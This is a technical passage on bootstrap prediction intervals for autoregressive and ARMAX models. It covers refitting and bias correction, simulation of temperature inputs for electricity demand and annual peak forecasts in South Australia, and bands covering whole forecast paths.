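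It is debatable whether fixing only the last p values is the right kind of conditioning. The forecast depends only on those values when the coefficients are known, but on the whole series when they are estimated, because the estimates use all of it. Pascual and colleagues cite Kabaila (1993) as questioning the practice. Kabaila's own intervals did poorly in their experiments. In the three-step case described below, his 80% intervals had an average width of 10.3 with 25 observations but covered only 64% of outcomes.

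Accounts of Stine's (1987) method, the earliest well-known one, conflict. Pascual and colleagues list it among the bootstraps that include parameter uncertainty. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025), in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, write that it does not reproduce the randomness of the estimates, so its intervals tend to cover too little. But they also write that Stine generated bootstrap values for the observed series, which would have little point unless he then re-estimated the model. Pascual and colleagues are therefore probably right. The confusion may come from a separate feature of Stine's method, which does not fix the last p values.

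### The 2004 experiment

The exponential-shock results in the previous section come from a larger experiment. Pascual and colleagues repeated the same test for several models, with series of 25, 50 or 100 observations and with normal, exponential or contaminated shocks. The contaminated shocks come from the mixture in which a tenth of the shocks lie far above the rest.

Their first model is an autoregression of order two:

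y(t) = 1.75·y(t−1) − 0.76·y(t−2) + ε(t)

It behaves like two first-order autoregressions in sequence, with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.80. The 0.95 is close to 1, the value for a random walk, so the series wanders for long stretches, and 25 observations reveal rather little about it. These are the results for normal shocks at three steps ahead, where the nominal level is 80% and the correct width is 7.83:

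| Observations | Formula: coverage (width) | Backward refitting, Thombs and Schucany | Forward refitting, Pascual and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.0% (7.31) | 70.1% (7.28) | 73.3% (8.07) |
| 50 | 75.7% (7.60) | 75.2% (7.49) | 76.9% (7.83) |
| 100 | 78.0% (7.74) | 77.6% (7.70) | 78.3% (7.80) |

The forward bootstrap gains 3.3 points at 25 observations, where the standard error of each figure is about 0.4. At 100 observations the gain is 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. An error that shrinks as the series gets longer should produce this pattern.

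It is not clear that refitting itself produced the gain, because the backward method also refits and did no better than the formula. Pascual and colleagues suggest that their advantage over the backward methods may come from less variable coefficient estimates, since their method does not fix the last p observations. This is hard to reconcile with their wider intervals, because less variable coefficients should make the intervals narrower.

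Even the better method falls well short of 80% coverage in the shortest series. Its average interval is wider than the correct one, but the extra width does not make up for intervals being in the wrong place. Coverage also varies a lot between series, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the forward bootstrap and 13 for the formula. A forecaster with one series of 25 observations could therefore easily have an "80%" interval that covers 60% or 90%. Refitting raises average coverage but does not reduce this variation.

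The three-step 80% case is also the most favourable one for the bootstrap. Pascual and colleagues had reported all the combinations in a 1999 working paper. For the same model with 25 observations and normal shocks, the bootstrap's advantage was 1.8 points for both the one-step 80% interval and the three-step 95% interval. It had no advantage for the one-step 95% interval, where the formula covered 92.2% and the bootstrap 92.1%. In a moving-average model, the formula's three-step 95% interval covered 94.9% and the bootstrap's 93.4%.

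With contaminated shocks, total coverage is nearly the same for both methods, but the misses fall in different places. At three steps and the 95% level, with 2.5% of outcomes meant to fall on each side, the figures for the autoregression were:

| Observations | Formula: coverage | Below / above | Forward bootstrap: coverage | Below / above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 87.5% | 2.3% / 10.2% | 87.8% | 6.3% / 6.0% |
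| 50 | 91.0% | 0.8% / 8.1% | 91.1% | 4.9% / 4.0% |
| 100 | 92.7% | 0.1% / 7.2% | 93.0% | 3.8% / 3.2% |

The formula and the bootstrap have similar overall coverage. With 100 observations, however, outcomes exceed the formula's upper limit almost three times as often as they should and almost never fall below its lower limit. Outcomes fall outside the bootstrap's limits slightly too often on both sides, and both rates are falling towards 2.5%. Most of the formula's remaining error comes from the shape it assumes for the forecast distribution.

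### A faulty column in the published tables

The most dramatic comparison in the 2004 paper is best ignored. It uses a model that needs differencing twice, (1 − B)²(1 − 0.5B)y(t) = ε(t), where B shifts a series back by one period. With normal shocks, the tables give the Box-Jenkins 95% interval an average three-step width of 27.1 to 27.7 and coverage of 98% to 99%. Pascual and colleagues conclude that standard intervals deteriorate very seriously at this horizon, even when errors are normal.

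The model's moving-average weights are 1, 2.5 and 4.25. Their squares add up to 25.31, which has a square root of 5.03, so the formula gives an interval 2 × 1.96 × 5.03 = 19.7 wide, not the width reported. The simulated futures in the same table also give 19.7, and the bootstrap gives 19.5 with 100 observations. With estimated parameters, the formula's width would deviate from 19.7 in short series and approach it in longer ones. The reported widths instead move further away, from 27.1 with 25 observations to 27.7 with 100. The intervals were probably miscalculated.

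The table for exponential shocks has the same fault. With 100 observations, it lists the three-step 80% normal interval as 17.9 wide, with 93.5% coverage. The formula gives a width of 12.9, which would cover 87.5% of outcomes with exponential shocks. The normal shape does cause too much coverage here, but less than the table suggests. The one-step figures from this model look right because they depend only on the first weight, which is always 1. The 2001 paper has the same inflated three-step widths, so its agreement with the 2004 paper does not confirm them.

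### Separating the shocks from the coefficients

The 2001 paper is more useful on another question. Pascual and colleagues ran the same bootstrap with and without refitting, which isolates the effect of the estimated coefficients. Their model has one autoregressive and one moving-average term, with coefficients of 0.7 and −0.3. With 25 observations, the one-step coverage was:

| Shocks and nominal level | Formula | Bootstrap without refitting | Bootstrap with refitting |
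|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 95% | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Exponential, 95% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Student's t, 80% | 82.0% | 74.1% | 78.8% |

Refitting adds between 2 and 5 points. With 100 observations it still adds 0.4 points for normal shocks, 1.8 for exponential ones and 0.8 for Student's t.

Pascual and colleagues remark on a surprising result in the first row: the formula, like the bootstrap without refitting, ignores parameter uncertainty, yet it does as well as the bootstrap that includes it. This may be because resampled shocks cannot fall outside the range of the residuals. With 25 residuals and no refitting, that restriction limits one-step coverage to about 24/26, or 92.3%, on average. The formula avoids this loss by taking its limits from the normal distribution, which is correct here. Refitting recovers about as much coverage as resampling loses, partly because varying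 the coefficients pushes some simulated values beyond the range possible without refitting. When the shocks are normal, a short series is a poor reason to replace the formula with a bootstrap.

A small medical example supports the same conclusion. Pascual and colleagues took 48 measurements of a hormone in a healthy woman, recorded every ten minutes, fitted an AR(1) to the first 40 and forecast the other eight. The 80% Box-Jenkins intervals contained three of the eight values, and the bootstrap intervals contained five. Eight forecasts from a single starting point prove very little, but the bootstrap intervals were almost identical with and without refitting, so their difference from the Box-Jenkins intervals came from the skewness of the residuals and hardly at all from coefficient error.

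The choice of estimator mattered more. The estimated coefficient was 0.48 with least squares and 0.68 with least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals and so gives less weight to extreme ones. With the higher estimate, the forecasts moved up, their mean squared error fell from 0.51 to 0.38, and the 80% bootstrap intervals now contained seven of the eight values. Large outliers can have a greater effect than this. According to *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020), they can severely bias the estimates and therefore the bootstrap intervals.

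### Predictive roots and pertinent intervals

Pascual and colleagues proved that the distribution of their simulated values converges to the right one as the series becomes infinitely long. Parameter uncertainty disappears in that limit, so this kind of proof cannot show whether a method handles it. The version without refitting also converges to the right distribution.

Pan and Politis, in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* (2016), apply a stricter requirement, which they call pertinence. It concerns the predictive root, the future observation minus its point forecast. One step ahead in an AR(1) with no intercept, the root is

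(φ − φ̂)·y(T) + ε(T+1)

where φ̂ is the estimate. A bootstrap is pertinent if it imitates both terms and keeps them independent of each other. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the comparison multiplies it by √n to keep it from vanishing. A bootstrap without refitting sets this term to zero and fails.

An earlier version of the 2024 paper on nonlinear models, *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023), lays out the steps:

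1. Fit the model and compute the point forecast.
2. Simulate an artificial history and estimate the coefficients from it.
3. Put the real last p values back at the end of that history.
4. Simulate the future with the original coefficients.
5. Forecast the same future with the new coefficients, and subtract this forecast from the simulated value. The difference is a bootstrap root.
6. Repeat, and add the quantiles of the roots to the point forecast from step 1.

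The original estimate now serves as the true value, and the new estimate as the forecaster's guess. Suppose the original estimate is 0.8, the last value is 3, the new estimate is 0.7 and the shock is +0.5. The simulated future is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.9, and the forecast of it is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The root is the difference, 0.8. It is added to the original forecast of 2.4, so this path contributes 3.2 to the interval. The method of Pascual and colleagues would contribute 0.7 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.6.

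When an estimator is biased, the two methods shift the interval in opposite directions. Suppose that estimates from series like this one are 0.08 too low on average. The true coefficient is then probably nearer 0.88 than 0.8, and the ideal forecast is about 2.64. The artificial histories come from a model with a coefficient of 0.8, so the estimates from them average 0.72. Simulating the future with these estimates centres the interval on 2.16, so the bias counts twice. The roots, by contrast, average (0.8 − 0.72) × 3 = 0.24, which moves the centre from 2.40 to 2.64.

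Pan and Politis also replace the ordinary residuals with predictive ones, which are computed by leaving each observation out of the fit in turn. In a regression with 25 observations and two coefficients, ordinary residuals are about 4% too small and predictive residuals about 4% too large, so predictive residuals are the more cautious choice. According to *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023), the two kinds converge as the series grows, so any benefit is limited to short series.

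### Bias near a unit root

Least squares underestimates the persistence of a short series. If the forecaster also estimates the mean, a standard approximation for the bias in the estimated AR(1) coefficient is −(1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true coefficient and n is the number of observations. For a true coefficient of 0.95 and 25 observations, the bias is about −0.15, so the average estimate is about 0.80.

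The effects of underestimating the coefficient grow with the horizon. After ten steps, a series with a coefficient of 0.95 keeps 60% of its initial distance from the mean, while a forecast made with 0.80 keeps 11%. The forecast therefore returns to the mean too soon, and its 95% interval is about a third too narrow, with a half-width of 3.25 instead of 5.03. The autoregression in the 2004 experiment has this problem, which probably explains much of the shortfall in coverage at 25 observations.

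Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, use the bootstrap to reduce the bias and allow for the uncertainty. The usual correction estimates the bias from the artificial histories. If the original estimate is 0.80 and the estimates from the artificial histories average 0.67, the estimated bias is −0.13, and subtracting this bias gives a corrected coefficient of 0.93. The forecaster simulates from the corrected model and applies the same correction to each new estimate.

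Bias correction can push the coefficient above 1. An original estimate of 0.90, with an estimated bias of about −0.15, would be corrected to 1.05, which makes the simulated paths grow without limit. Programs therefore need a rule for pulling such values back below 1. The correction also increases the sampling error of the estimate, by about 12% with 25 observations. Clements and Kim (2007), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series*, compare three remedies designed for highly persistent series.

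"Bias correction" has a second meaning in this literature. McCullough's *Bootstrapping forecast intervals* (1994) found substantial differences between intervals from the Box-Jenkins method, a naive bootstrap and a bias-correction bootstrap. The bias-correction bootstrap uses a method of Bradley Efron's that adjusts the quantiles taken from the simulated values without changing the coefficients.

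### When the number of lags is unknown

In practice the number of lags, p, which we have so far treated as known, is also estimated from the data, often by minimising Akaike's information criterion, n·ln(residual variance) + 2p. A different sample might have led to a different p. Grigoletto's *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressions* (1998) presents intervals that allow for the estimation of both the order and the coefficients. The natural way to do this is to choose p again for each artificial history, so that some paths come from a model with one lag and others from a model with four. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* (2004) combines this repeated choice with a bias correction that is quick to compute, which matters when the simulation repeats it thousands of times.

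The true autoregression may have infinitely many lags. For example, a moving-average model with a coefficient of 0.5 is equivalent to an autoregression with coefficients 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on. The sieve bootstrap approximates such a model with a finite autoregression and uses more lags for longer series, so that the approximation improves. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive models of unknown or infinite lag order* (2002) studies this situation in small samples, using Akaike's criterion to choose the order. Zagdanski's low coverage in the previous section came from a sieve bootstrap, so the method still needs to account for shrunken residuals and estimation error.

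### Reweighting instead of simulating the past

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero vary the coefficients more directly, without simulating a new history. They use a multiplier bootstrap, which keeps the real history and reweights it. In each repetition they draw a random positive weight for every observation, for example from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and re-estimate the coefficients with those weights. An observation with a weight of 2.3 therefore affects the estimates in that repetition much more than one with a weight of 0.1. The future paths still start from the real last values. They estimate by least absolute deviations and offer two versions, one that takes quantiles of the simulated values and one that uses predictive roots with leave-one-out residuals.

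They tested both against the older methods on 500 simulated series per setting. For an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6, normal shocks and 25 observations, the 95% intervals performed as follows:

| Method | One step: coverage (width) | Three steps: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interval | 95.0% (3.92) | 95.0% (4.78) |
| Formula | 91.3% (3.72) | 89.0% (4.35) |
| Cao and co-authors, no refitting | 90.9% (3.87) | 88.7% (4.39) |
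| Thombs and Schucany | 91.9% (3.95) | 89.7% (4.51) |
| Pascual and colleagues | 91.9% (3.98) | 90.1% (4.57) |
| The same with least absolute deviations | 92.8% (4.20) | 91.8% (4.95) |
| Pan and Politis | 93.8% (4.29) | 92.0% (5.03) |
| Multiplier, quantiles | 93.2% (4.18) | 93.2% (5.52) |
| Multiplier, roots | 93.6% (4.40) | 93.4% (5.63) |

The standard errors of the coverages are about 0.3 points. Leaving out the coefficient error makes relatively little difference here, since the coverages of the methods without refitting are within 1.5 points of those of the Thombs and Schucany method and the Pascual and colleagues method. The larger gains come from predictive roots, leave-one-out residuals and the multiplier scheme.

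Part of that gain comes from width, since the multiplier intervals at three steps are 15% to 18% wider than the correct one. Least absolute deviations is a less precise estimator than least squares when the shocks are normal, so its coefficients vary more between repetitions and the intervals widen. Switching the method of Pascual and colleagues to least absolute deviations raises its three-step coverage by 1.6 points, at least partly for this reason. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero do not report an interval score, so it is hard to say whether the extra coverage is worth the extra width. This question matters less with 50 observations, where the quantile version covers 94.1% at three steps with a width of 5.08, against 92.5% and 4.65 for Pascual and colleagues.

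The quantile version saves more time on longer series, where parameter uncertainty matters less. With 500 observations, it took 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for the method of Pascual and colleagues. With 50 observations, the times were 0.83 and 0.90 seconds.

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero also forecast the United States unemployment rate, measured twice a year since 1948, from a moving window of 50 observations. Four steps ahead, the 95% formula interval and the method of Pascual and colleagues each covered 82% of the outcomes. Pan and Politis's method covered 88% and the quantile multiplier method 92%. The multiplier intervals were wider, at 7.2 percentage points against 4.9 for the formula. The ranking is uncertain because there are only about 100 forecasts and they overlap, but the gap between the formula's coverage and 95% is too large to attribute to chance.

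The second application forecast weekly petrol prices from a window of 600 observations, so errors in the coefficients should have been small. Yet the 95% intervals from every method based on an ordinary autoregression, new or old, covered only 79% to 89% of the outcomes. Earlier work on this series had found that prices drift like a random walk after large upward shocks and return towards a mean after small or negative ones. A quantile autoregression allows for this by letting the coefficients depend on the size of the shock, and intervals based on it covered 94% to 98%. In simulations from such a process, the ordinary methods got worse as the series grew from 100 to 1,000 observations. Refitting a model many times shows how uncertain its coefficients are, but every refit has the same form, so the interval doesn't account for errors in that form.

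## Electricity demand and temperature: models with outside inputs

The models so far forecast a series from its own past. Electricity demand also depends on the weather, the calendar and the price of power. In a model without these inputs, the effect of a heatwave appears as a run of random shocks. Adding the inputs makes the shocks smaller, but the forecaster must then supply the inputs' future values, and standard software computes the interval as if those values were certain.

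### Two ways to add an input

The ARMAX model puts the series' own lags, lagged shocks and outside inputs in one equation. Its name is short for "autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs", and Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, describe it as an extension of the ARMA model for a single outcome variable. With one term of each kind, it is

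y(t) = φ·y(t−1) + β·x(t) + ε(t) + θ·ε(t−1)

where x(t) is the input, such as the day's temperature. "Exogenous" means that the input affects the series but the series does not affect the input. This is true of temperature. It is less true of price, since high demand pushes up wholesale prices.

The main alternative is regression with ARMA errors:

y(t) = β·x(t) + n(t)

n(t) = φ·n(t−1) + ε(t) + θ·ε(t−1)

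Here n(t) is the part of the series that the input doesn't explain. The two models look alike, but β means different things in them. Suppose φ is 0.8, β is 1, and the input rises by one unit and stays there. The total effect on the series is:

| Period after the rise | ARMAX | Regression with ARMA errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 1.00 |
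| Eventually | 5.00 | 1.00 |

In ARMAX, 80% of each period's effect carries over to the next and adds to the direct effect there, so the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. In the regression form, only n(t) carries over, and the input is not part of it. Substituting n(t) = y(t) − β·x(t) makes the difference explicit:

y(t) = φ·y(t−1) + β·x(t) − φβ·x(t−1) + ε(t) + θ·ε(t−1)

This is ARMAX with one extra term, −φβ·x(t−1), which exactly cancels the carry-over. A forecaster who is unsure which model to use can give x(t−1) a free coefficient and see whether the estimate is closer to zero or to −φβ.

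Rob Hyndman explained this distinction in *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010), a post on the blog Research tips. He prefers the regression form because β keeps its usual meaning, and he thinks the two models forecast about equally well. That is probably right if the input keeps varying as it did in the past, since both models are fitted to the same history. It is less certain if the input shifts permanently, because the forecast then depends heavily on whether the effect builds up.

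Hyndman also points out that both models are special cases of the transfer function model, in which the effects of inputs and shocks can fade at different rates. In ARMAX, φ controls both rates, while in the regression form an input's effect disappears as soon as the input returns to normal.

The names of software functions add to the confusion. Given an input, R's arima function fits a regression with ARIMA errors. The arimax function in the TSA package fits a transfer function model, which is not an ARIMAX model either. R-bloggers' *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024) discusses the same confusion with the example of daily car counts in a parking lot, where the inputs are temporary events. If an event brings 100 extra cars and φ is 0.8, ARMAX forecasts 80 extra cars for the next day, when the event is over, while a regression with ARIMA errors forecasts none.

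Copying estimates from R into a separate simulation can also introduce a sign error, because R writes moving-average terms with a plus sign and the Box-Jenkins convention uses a minus. With φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the second moving-average weight is 1.3. The wrong sign makes it 0.3, which makes the two-step interval 36% too narrow.

### Simulating with given inputs

An ARMAX path uses the same recursion as before, with the future inputs added at each step. An asterisk marks simulated values, and e(T) is the last residual:

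y*(T+1) = φ·y(T) + β·x(T+1) + θ·e(T) + ε*(T+1)

y*(T+2) = φ·y*(T+1) + β·x(T+2) + θ·ε*(T+1) + ε*(T+2)

Suppose φ is 0.5, β is 2, θ is 0.3, the last observation is 10 and the last residual is 1. If the next two inputs are 4 and 5 and the drawn shocks are +2 and −1, the first simulated value is 5 + 8 + 0.3 + 2 = 15.3. The second is 7.65 + 10 + 0.6 − 1 = 17.25.

For the regression form, the forecaster simulates n(t) and adds β·x(t) at each step. The shocks must come from the residuals that estimate ε(t), not from the regression errors n(t). *Dynamic regression*, a set of lecture slides, states that only ε(t) is white noise. If n(t) is a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.8, its standard deviation is 1.67 times that of ε(t). Drawing at random from the regression errors would therefore make the one-step interval 67% too wide and remove the persistence that later steps depend on.

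Moving-average terms, which carry lagged shocks, do not make it much harder to bootstrap a forecast. In *UFORECAST*, a forum thread about the econometrics program RATS, the user ac_1 asked whether these terms rule out the bootstrap. Tom Doan, the program's developer, answered that they complicate resampling an entire history, but that a forecast starts from observed data and needs only future shocks. An interval that also allows for error in the coefficients would still need the artificial histories described in the previous section.

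If every path uses the same inputs, the inputs move all the paths up or down together. In a linear model, they change the centre of the interval but not its width. The Box-Jenkins formula still gives the width if the shocks are normal.

### Known, assumed and forecast inputs

Some future inputs are known, such as weekdays, public holidays and the date of a tariff change already in law, so the interval needs no correction for them.

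Other inputs, such as price, are set by assumption. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *South Australian Supply and Demand Outlook* (2011) uses a Monash University estimate that the price elasticity of annual demand is −0.25, with slightly less than half of that applying to peak demand. A 10% price rise would lower annual demand by about 2.5% and the peak by a little over 1%. Because the future price is unknown, the forecaster can assume a value and compute an interval, but that interval holds only for that scenario. Three price scenarios give three forecast distributions. Combining them into one prediction interval requires a probability for each scenario, so the range from the lowest scenario to the highest is not a prediction interval.

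Climate studies use scenarios in the same way. Ordóñez et al. (2021) generated daily electricity demand series for Spain at different levels of warming, assuming that demand will keep responding to temperature as it does now. Their results describe demand at each level of warming but don't estimate how likely that level is.

Temperature next week or next summer is an input that the forecaster has to forecast. If the forecaster inserts a single forecast of it and treats that as given, the interval omits the error in that forecast. Suppose that each degree adds 2 units of demand, the shocks have a standard deviation of 3, and the temperature forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 2. If the two errors are independent and normal, the variance of the demand forecast error is

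3² + 2² × 2² = 9 + 16 = 25

The correct 95% half-width is 1.96 × 5 = 9.8. Software that treats the temperature as known gives a half-width of 1.96 × 3 = 5.9, and the resulting interval covers only 76% of outcomes. Its expected interval score is 35.3, compared with 23.4 for the correct interval. Better modelling of the shocks would barely help, since almost two-thirds of the variance comes from the temperature forecast.

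The remedy is to simulate the input as well:

1. Simulate a future path for the temperature.
2. Draw a path of demand shocks.
3. Run the demand model forward with both, which gives one demand path.
4. Repeat with a new temperature path and new shocks each time.

The temperature has to be simulated as a path because its forecast errors usually persist. If a hot spell arrives unexpectedly, the temperature forecast may be too low for several days. Take an ARMAX model with φ = 0.8, no moving-average term and the numbers above. Three steps ahead, the 95% half-width is:

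| Temperature forecast error | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 8.4 |
| Independent from step to step | 14.0 |
| The same at all three steps | 20.9 |

Real temperatures fall between the cases in the last two rows. Drawing each day's temperature separately would make the interval too narrow, even if the draws came from the right distribution.

Inputs also depend on one another, so a simulation should take the temperatures at two weather stations, or temperature and humidity, from the same dates. Demand shocks may also depend on temperature. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the inputs in the sample, but the residuals may still be larger in extreme heat. Drawing them without regard to temperature would then understate the uncertainty on the days when demand is most likely to set a record. A simple precaution is to draw the shocks for hot days from the residuals of past hot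 days, if the sample has enough such days.

Simulating the temperature can change the point forecast as well. Suppose that air conditioning adds 50 megawatts for every degree above 25, and that tomorrow will be either 20 or 30 degrees with equal chance. A forecast based on the average temperature, 25, adds nothing for air conditioning. Simulating both temperatures adds 0 and 250 megawatts, an average of 125.

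### Forecasting the annual peak

The highest demand of the year determines how much generating capacity a power system needs. Hyndman and Fan (2010), in *Density Forecasting for Long-Term Peak Electricity Demand*, forecast its distribution for South Australia by simulating whole summers. Their model is a semi-parametric regression, not an ARMAX model, and it has no lagged demand among its inputs. "Semi-parametric" means that some effects have ordinary coefficients while others follow smooth curves estimated from the data:

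log demand = calendar effects + smooth functions of recent temperatures + economic and demographic terms + error

Each half-hour of the day has its own equation, since a temperature of 35 degrees affects demand differently at 4 am and 4 pm. The equations also include temperatures from earlier hours and days, because buildings that have been heating up for three days need more cooling.

All three kinds of input appear in the simulation. The calendar is known, the economic variables follow assumed scenarios, and the temperatures come from what Hyndman and Fan call a seasonal bootstrap with variable blocks. It works as follows:

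1. Divide each past summer into blocks of several days, keeping the half-hourly temperatures in each block in their original order.
2. Build a new summer from these blocks. Each block comes from a randomly chosen year but stays at about the same time of the season.
3. Vary the lengths and starting dates of the blocks by a few days at random.

A simulated summer might therefore take its early December from 2001, its mid-December from 1998 and its late December from 2006. The blocks preserve the daily cycle and most hot spells. They start at midnight, so any temperature jump between blocks occurs when demand is rarely near its peak.

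With ten past summers, each divided into fifteen fixed blocks, there are 10¹⁵ possible summers, but the temperature at 4 pm on 20 January can take only ten values. The third step shifts the blocks, which adds the values from neighbouring days.

Hyndman and Fan also resample the model's residuals in blocks. If demand is higher than the equation predicts at 3 pm, it is usually still higher at 3.30, and drawing each half-hour's residual separately would lose this persistence. Persistence matters for the peak because a long run of positive errors is more likely to coincide with the hottest hours than to average out over them, and it matters even more for total demand over a day.

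The model simulates demand for each half-hour of a summer, and the largest value is that summer's peak. The peaks from thousands of simulated summers form the forecast distribution. Planners describe this distribution by probability of exceedance. For example, the 10% level is the level that peak demand has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding in a given year.

Separate intervals for each day would not give this level. Suppose the highest demand on each of 100 summer days is normal, with the same mean and standard deviation, and independent of the other days. The upper limit of each daily 95% interval is then 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, while the median annual peak is 2.46 above it and the 10% level is about 3.1 above it. Dependence between days lowers the last two numbers by an amount that the simulation estimates.

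Doan told ac_1 that resampling residuals usually makes little difference to ARIMA intervals but is more useful for tail events. The annual demand peak is such an event. He also guessed that fat-tailed residuals matter less than the choice of model and estimation error. For a forecast of summer demand several years ahead, the economic assumptions are probably also among the larger sources of uncertainty.

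### Checking the peak forecasts

In *Density forecasting for long-term peak electricity demand*, Hyndman and Fan compared their forecasts with actual demand in the summer of 2007/08. The working paper, Hyndman and Fan (2008), already included this check. One summer has only one annual peak, so the comparison can reveal a gross error but provides very little evidence about coverage. Weekly peaks provide more comparisons, although they share the same weather and economic conditions.

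Even ten summers of data would be too few to show whether the 10% level is correct. If it is, there is a 35% chance that demand never exceeds it in ten years. If the true probability of exceeding it is 20% a year, that chance is still 11%.

AEMO's *2010 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2010) describes another check, called backcasting, which runs the model over a past period and compares the result with actual demand. Because past inputs are known, backcasting with actual temperatures tests the demand equation but not the simulated weather or the economic assumptions. Forecast intervals can therefore be far too narrow even when the backcasts are accurate.

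Hyndman wrote on R-bloggers (2014) that the method was widely used in Australia for long-term peak forecasts, and released an R package for it. Broadstock's *Incorporating Weather and Climate Features into a Long-Range Electricity Demand Forecasting Framework* also uses a double seasonal bootstrap, which accounts for both the time of day and the time of year. The procedure in AEMO's *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methodology* (2023) follows a similar order. It simulates the weather for a base year, forecasts the probabilities of exceedance for that year, and then extends them to later years.

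The weak point of resampling temperatures is the assumption that past temperatures represent future ones. Ekanayake, Boland and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of changes in peak temperature impact on energy demand*, note that temperature extremes in South Australia have increased significantly over the past few decades, which raises demand for cooling. Resampled temperatures cannot exceed the highest on record, and a summer from the 1990s is as likely to be drawn as a recent one. Adding a degree or two to every temperature would correct the average but leave the variability unchanged. Heatwaves longer than any block are also too rare in the simulation, because they require two hot blocks in a row and the year for each block is chosen independently.

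Another approach is to model the maxima directly. AEMO's *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methodology* (2021) includes a half-hourly demand model and one based on the generalised extreme value distribution, a standard model for the largest of many values. This distribution can assign a probability to peaks higher than any on record, but when there are few past maxima, that probability depends heavily on the distribution's assumed shape. It also doesn't produce a half-hourly path, which planners need to work out, for example, how long a battery would have to run.

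### Sums, maxima and crossing times

Simulated paths can be used to forecast any quantity that can be computed from a single path, such as the total in the earlier gas example. For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and shocks of variance 1, the correct 95% interval for the sum of the next twelve values has a half-width of 24.6. Adding up the twelve separate half-widths gives 35.9, and treating the twelve forecast errors as independent gives 10.4. The separate intervals are the same in all three calculations, so they aren't enough to determine the interval for the sum.

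Here the correct interval also has a formula, because a sum is linear. Maxima and crossing times generally have no convenient formula. The three paths worked out by hand for the AR(1) were:

| Path | y(T+1) | y(T+2) | y(T+3) | Maximum | First value above 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.90 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 2.90 | none |
| B | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.82 | none |
| C | 3.70 | 2.86 | 3.99 | 3.99 | step 3 |

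The average maximum is 2.57, while the highest of the three step-by-step averages is 2.33. The average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages, because different paths can peak at different times. Using the highest point forecast as the expected peak therefore generally gives a value that is too low.

A planner could use the last column to see when demand first exceeds capacity. With thousands of paths, the share that have exceeded capacity by each date estimates the probability that new capacity is needed by then. Adding up the probabilities that demand is above capacity at each date would count a path several times if it stays above capacity.

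### Intervals for an entire path

Sometimes the forecaster wants a band that contains the entire future path with a stated probability. Separate intervals for each period do not provide one. The chance that twelve 95% intervals all contain the actual values is 54% if the errors are independent, and can be anywhere between 40% and 95% if they are not.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of horizons. For a 95% band over twelve steps, each interval then has a level of 99.58%, and the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.87. Wolf and Wunderli (2014), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, call this crude and unnecessarily wide, but the excess width depends on the series. If the errors are independent, the exact multiplier is 2.86, so the Bonferroni band is barely wider than necessary. The excess is larger when errors persist from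 one horizon to the next, as they do in most forecasts several steps ahead.

Wolf and Wunderli instead find the multiplier by simulation:

1. Simulate an artificial history and a future to go with it.
2. Re-estimate the model on the history, forecast the future, and compute a standard error for each horizon.
3. Divide each forecast error by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value over all horizons.
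4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. For a 90% band, the multiplier is the 90% quantile of the recorded values.
5. At each horizon, the band is the real forecast plus or minus the multiplier times the standard error.

If the standardised errors on one simulated path are 0.4, −1.1 and 2.3, the recorded value is 2.3. A band with a multiplier of 2.3 or more would contain the whole path.

Over a long horizon, a forecaster may accept one or two values outside the band. Recording the third-largest error in step 3 instead of the largest gives a narrower band, and with 90% probability at most two values should fall outside it.

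Wolf and Wunderli compared their method with separate intervals and two earlier bands. The Scheffé band assumes normal errors and derives its limits from an elliptical region. The neighbouring-paths band discards the 10% of simulated paths farthest from the forecast and draws an envelope around the rest. For an autoregression with coefficients 1.25 and −0.75, 100 observations and normal shocks, the probability of containing the whole path, with average widths in brackets, was:

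| Method, nominal level 90% | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% intervals | 64.2% (5.4) | 46.5% (6.1) | 27.2% (6.7) |
| Scheffé band | 86.1% (8.0) | 85.3% (10.8) | 84.2% (13.4) |
| Neighbouring paths | 88.2% (7.6) | 87.4% (9.5) | 86.0% (11.2) |
| Wolf and Wunderli | 90.0% (7.7) | 89.4% (9.6) | 89.3% (11.4) |
| The same, two misses allowed | 89.8% (5.1) | 89.5% (7.1) | 89.3% (9.0) |

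In the last row, a path counts as contained if at most two of its values fall outside the band. Allowing two misses over twelve steps makes the band about a quarter narrower. The Scheffé band is wider than Wolf and Wunderli's at every horizon and has lower coverage. The neighbouring-paths band has slightly lower coverage than Wolf and Wunderli's but is also slightly narrower.

Separate intervals miss part of the path more often when the series is less persistent. In moving-average models with 100 observations, they contained the whole twelve-step path about 32% of the time, close to the 28% expected under independence. In a much more persistent autoregression, they contained it 62.5% of the time. The new band contained the whole path between 88% and 91% of the time in both cases, and 88.5% of the time when the data came from a nonlinear model that the fitted autoregression could not represent.

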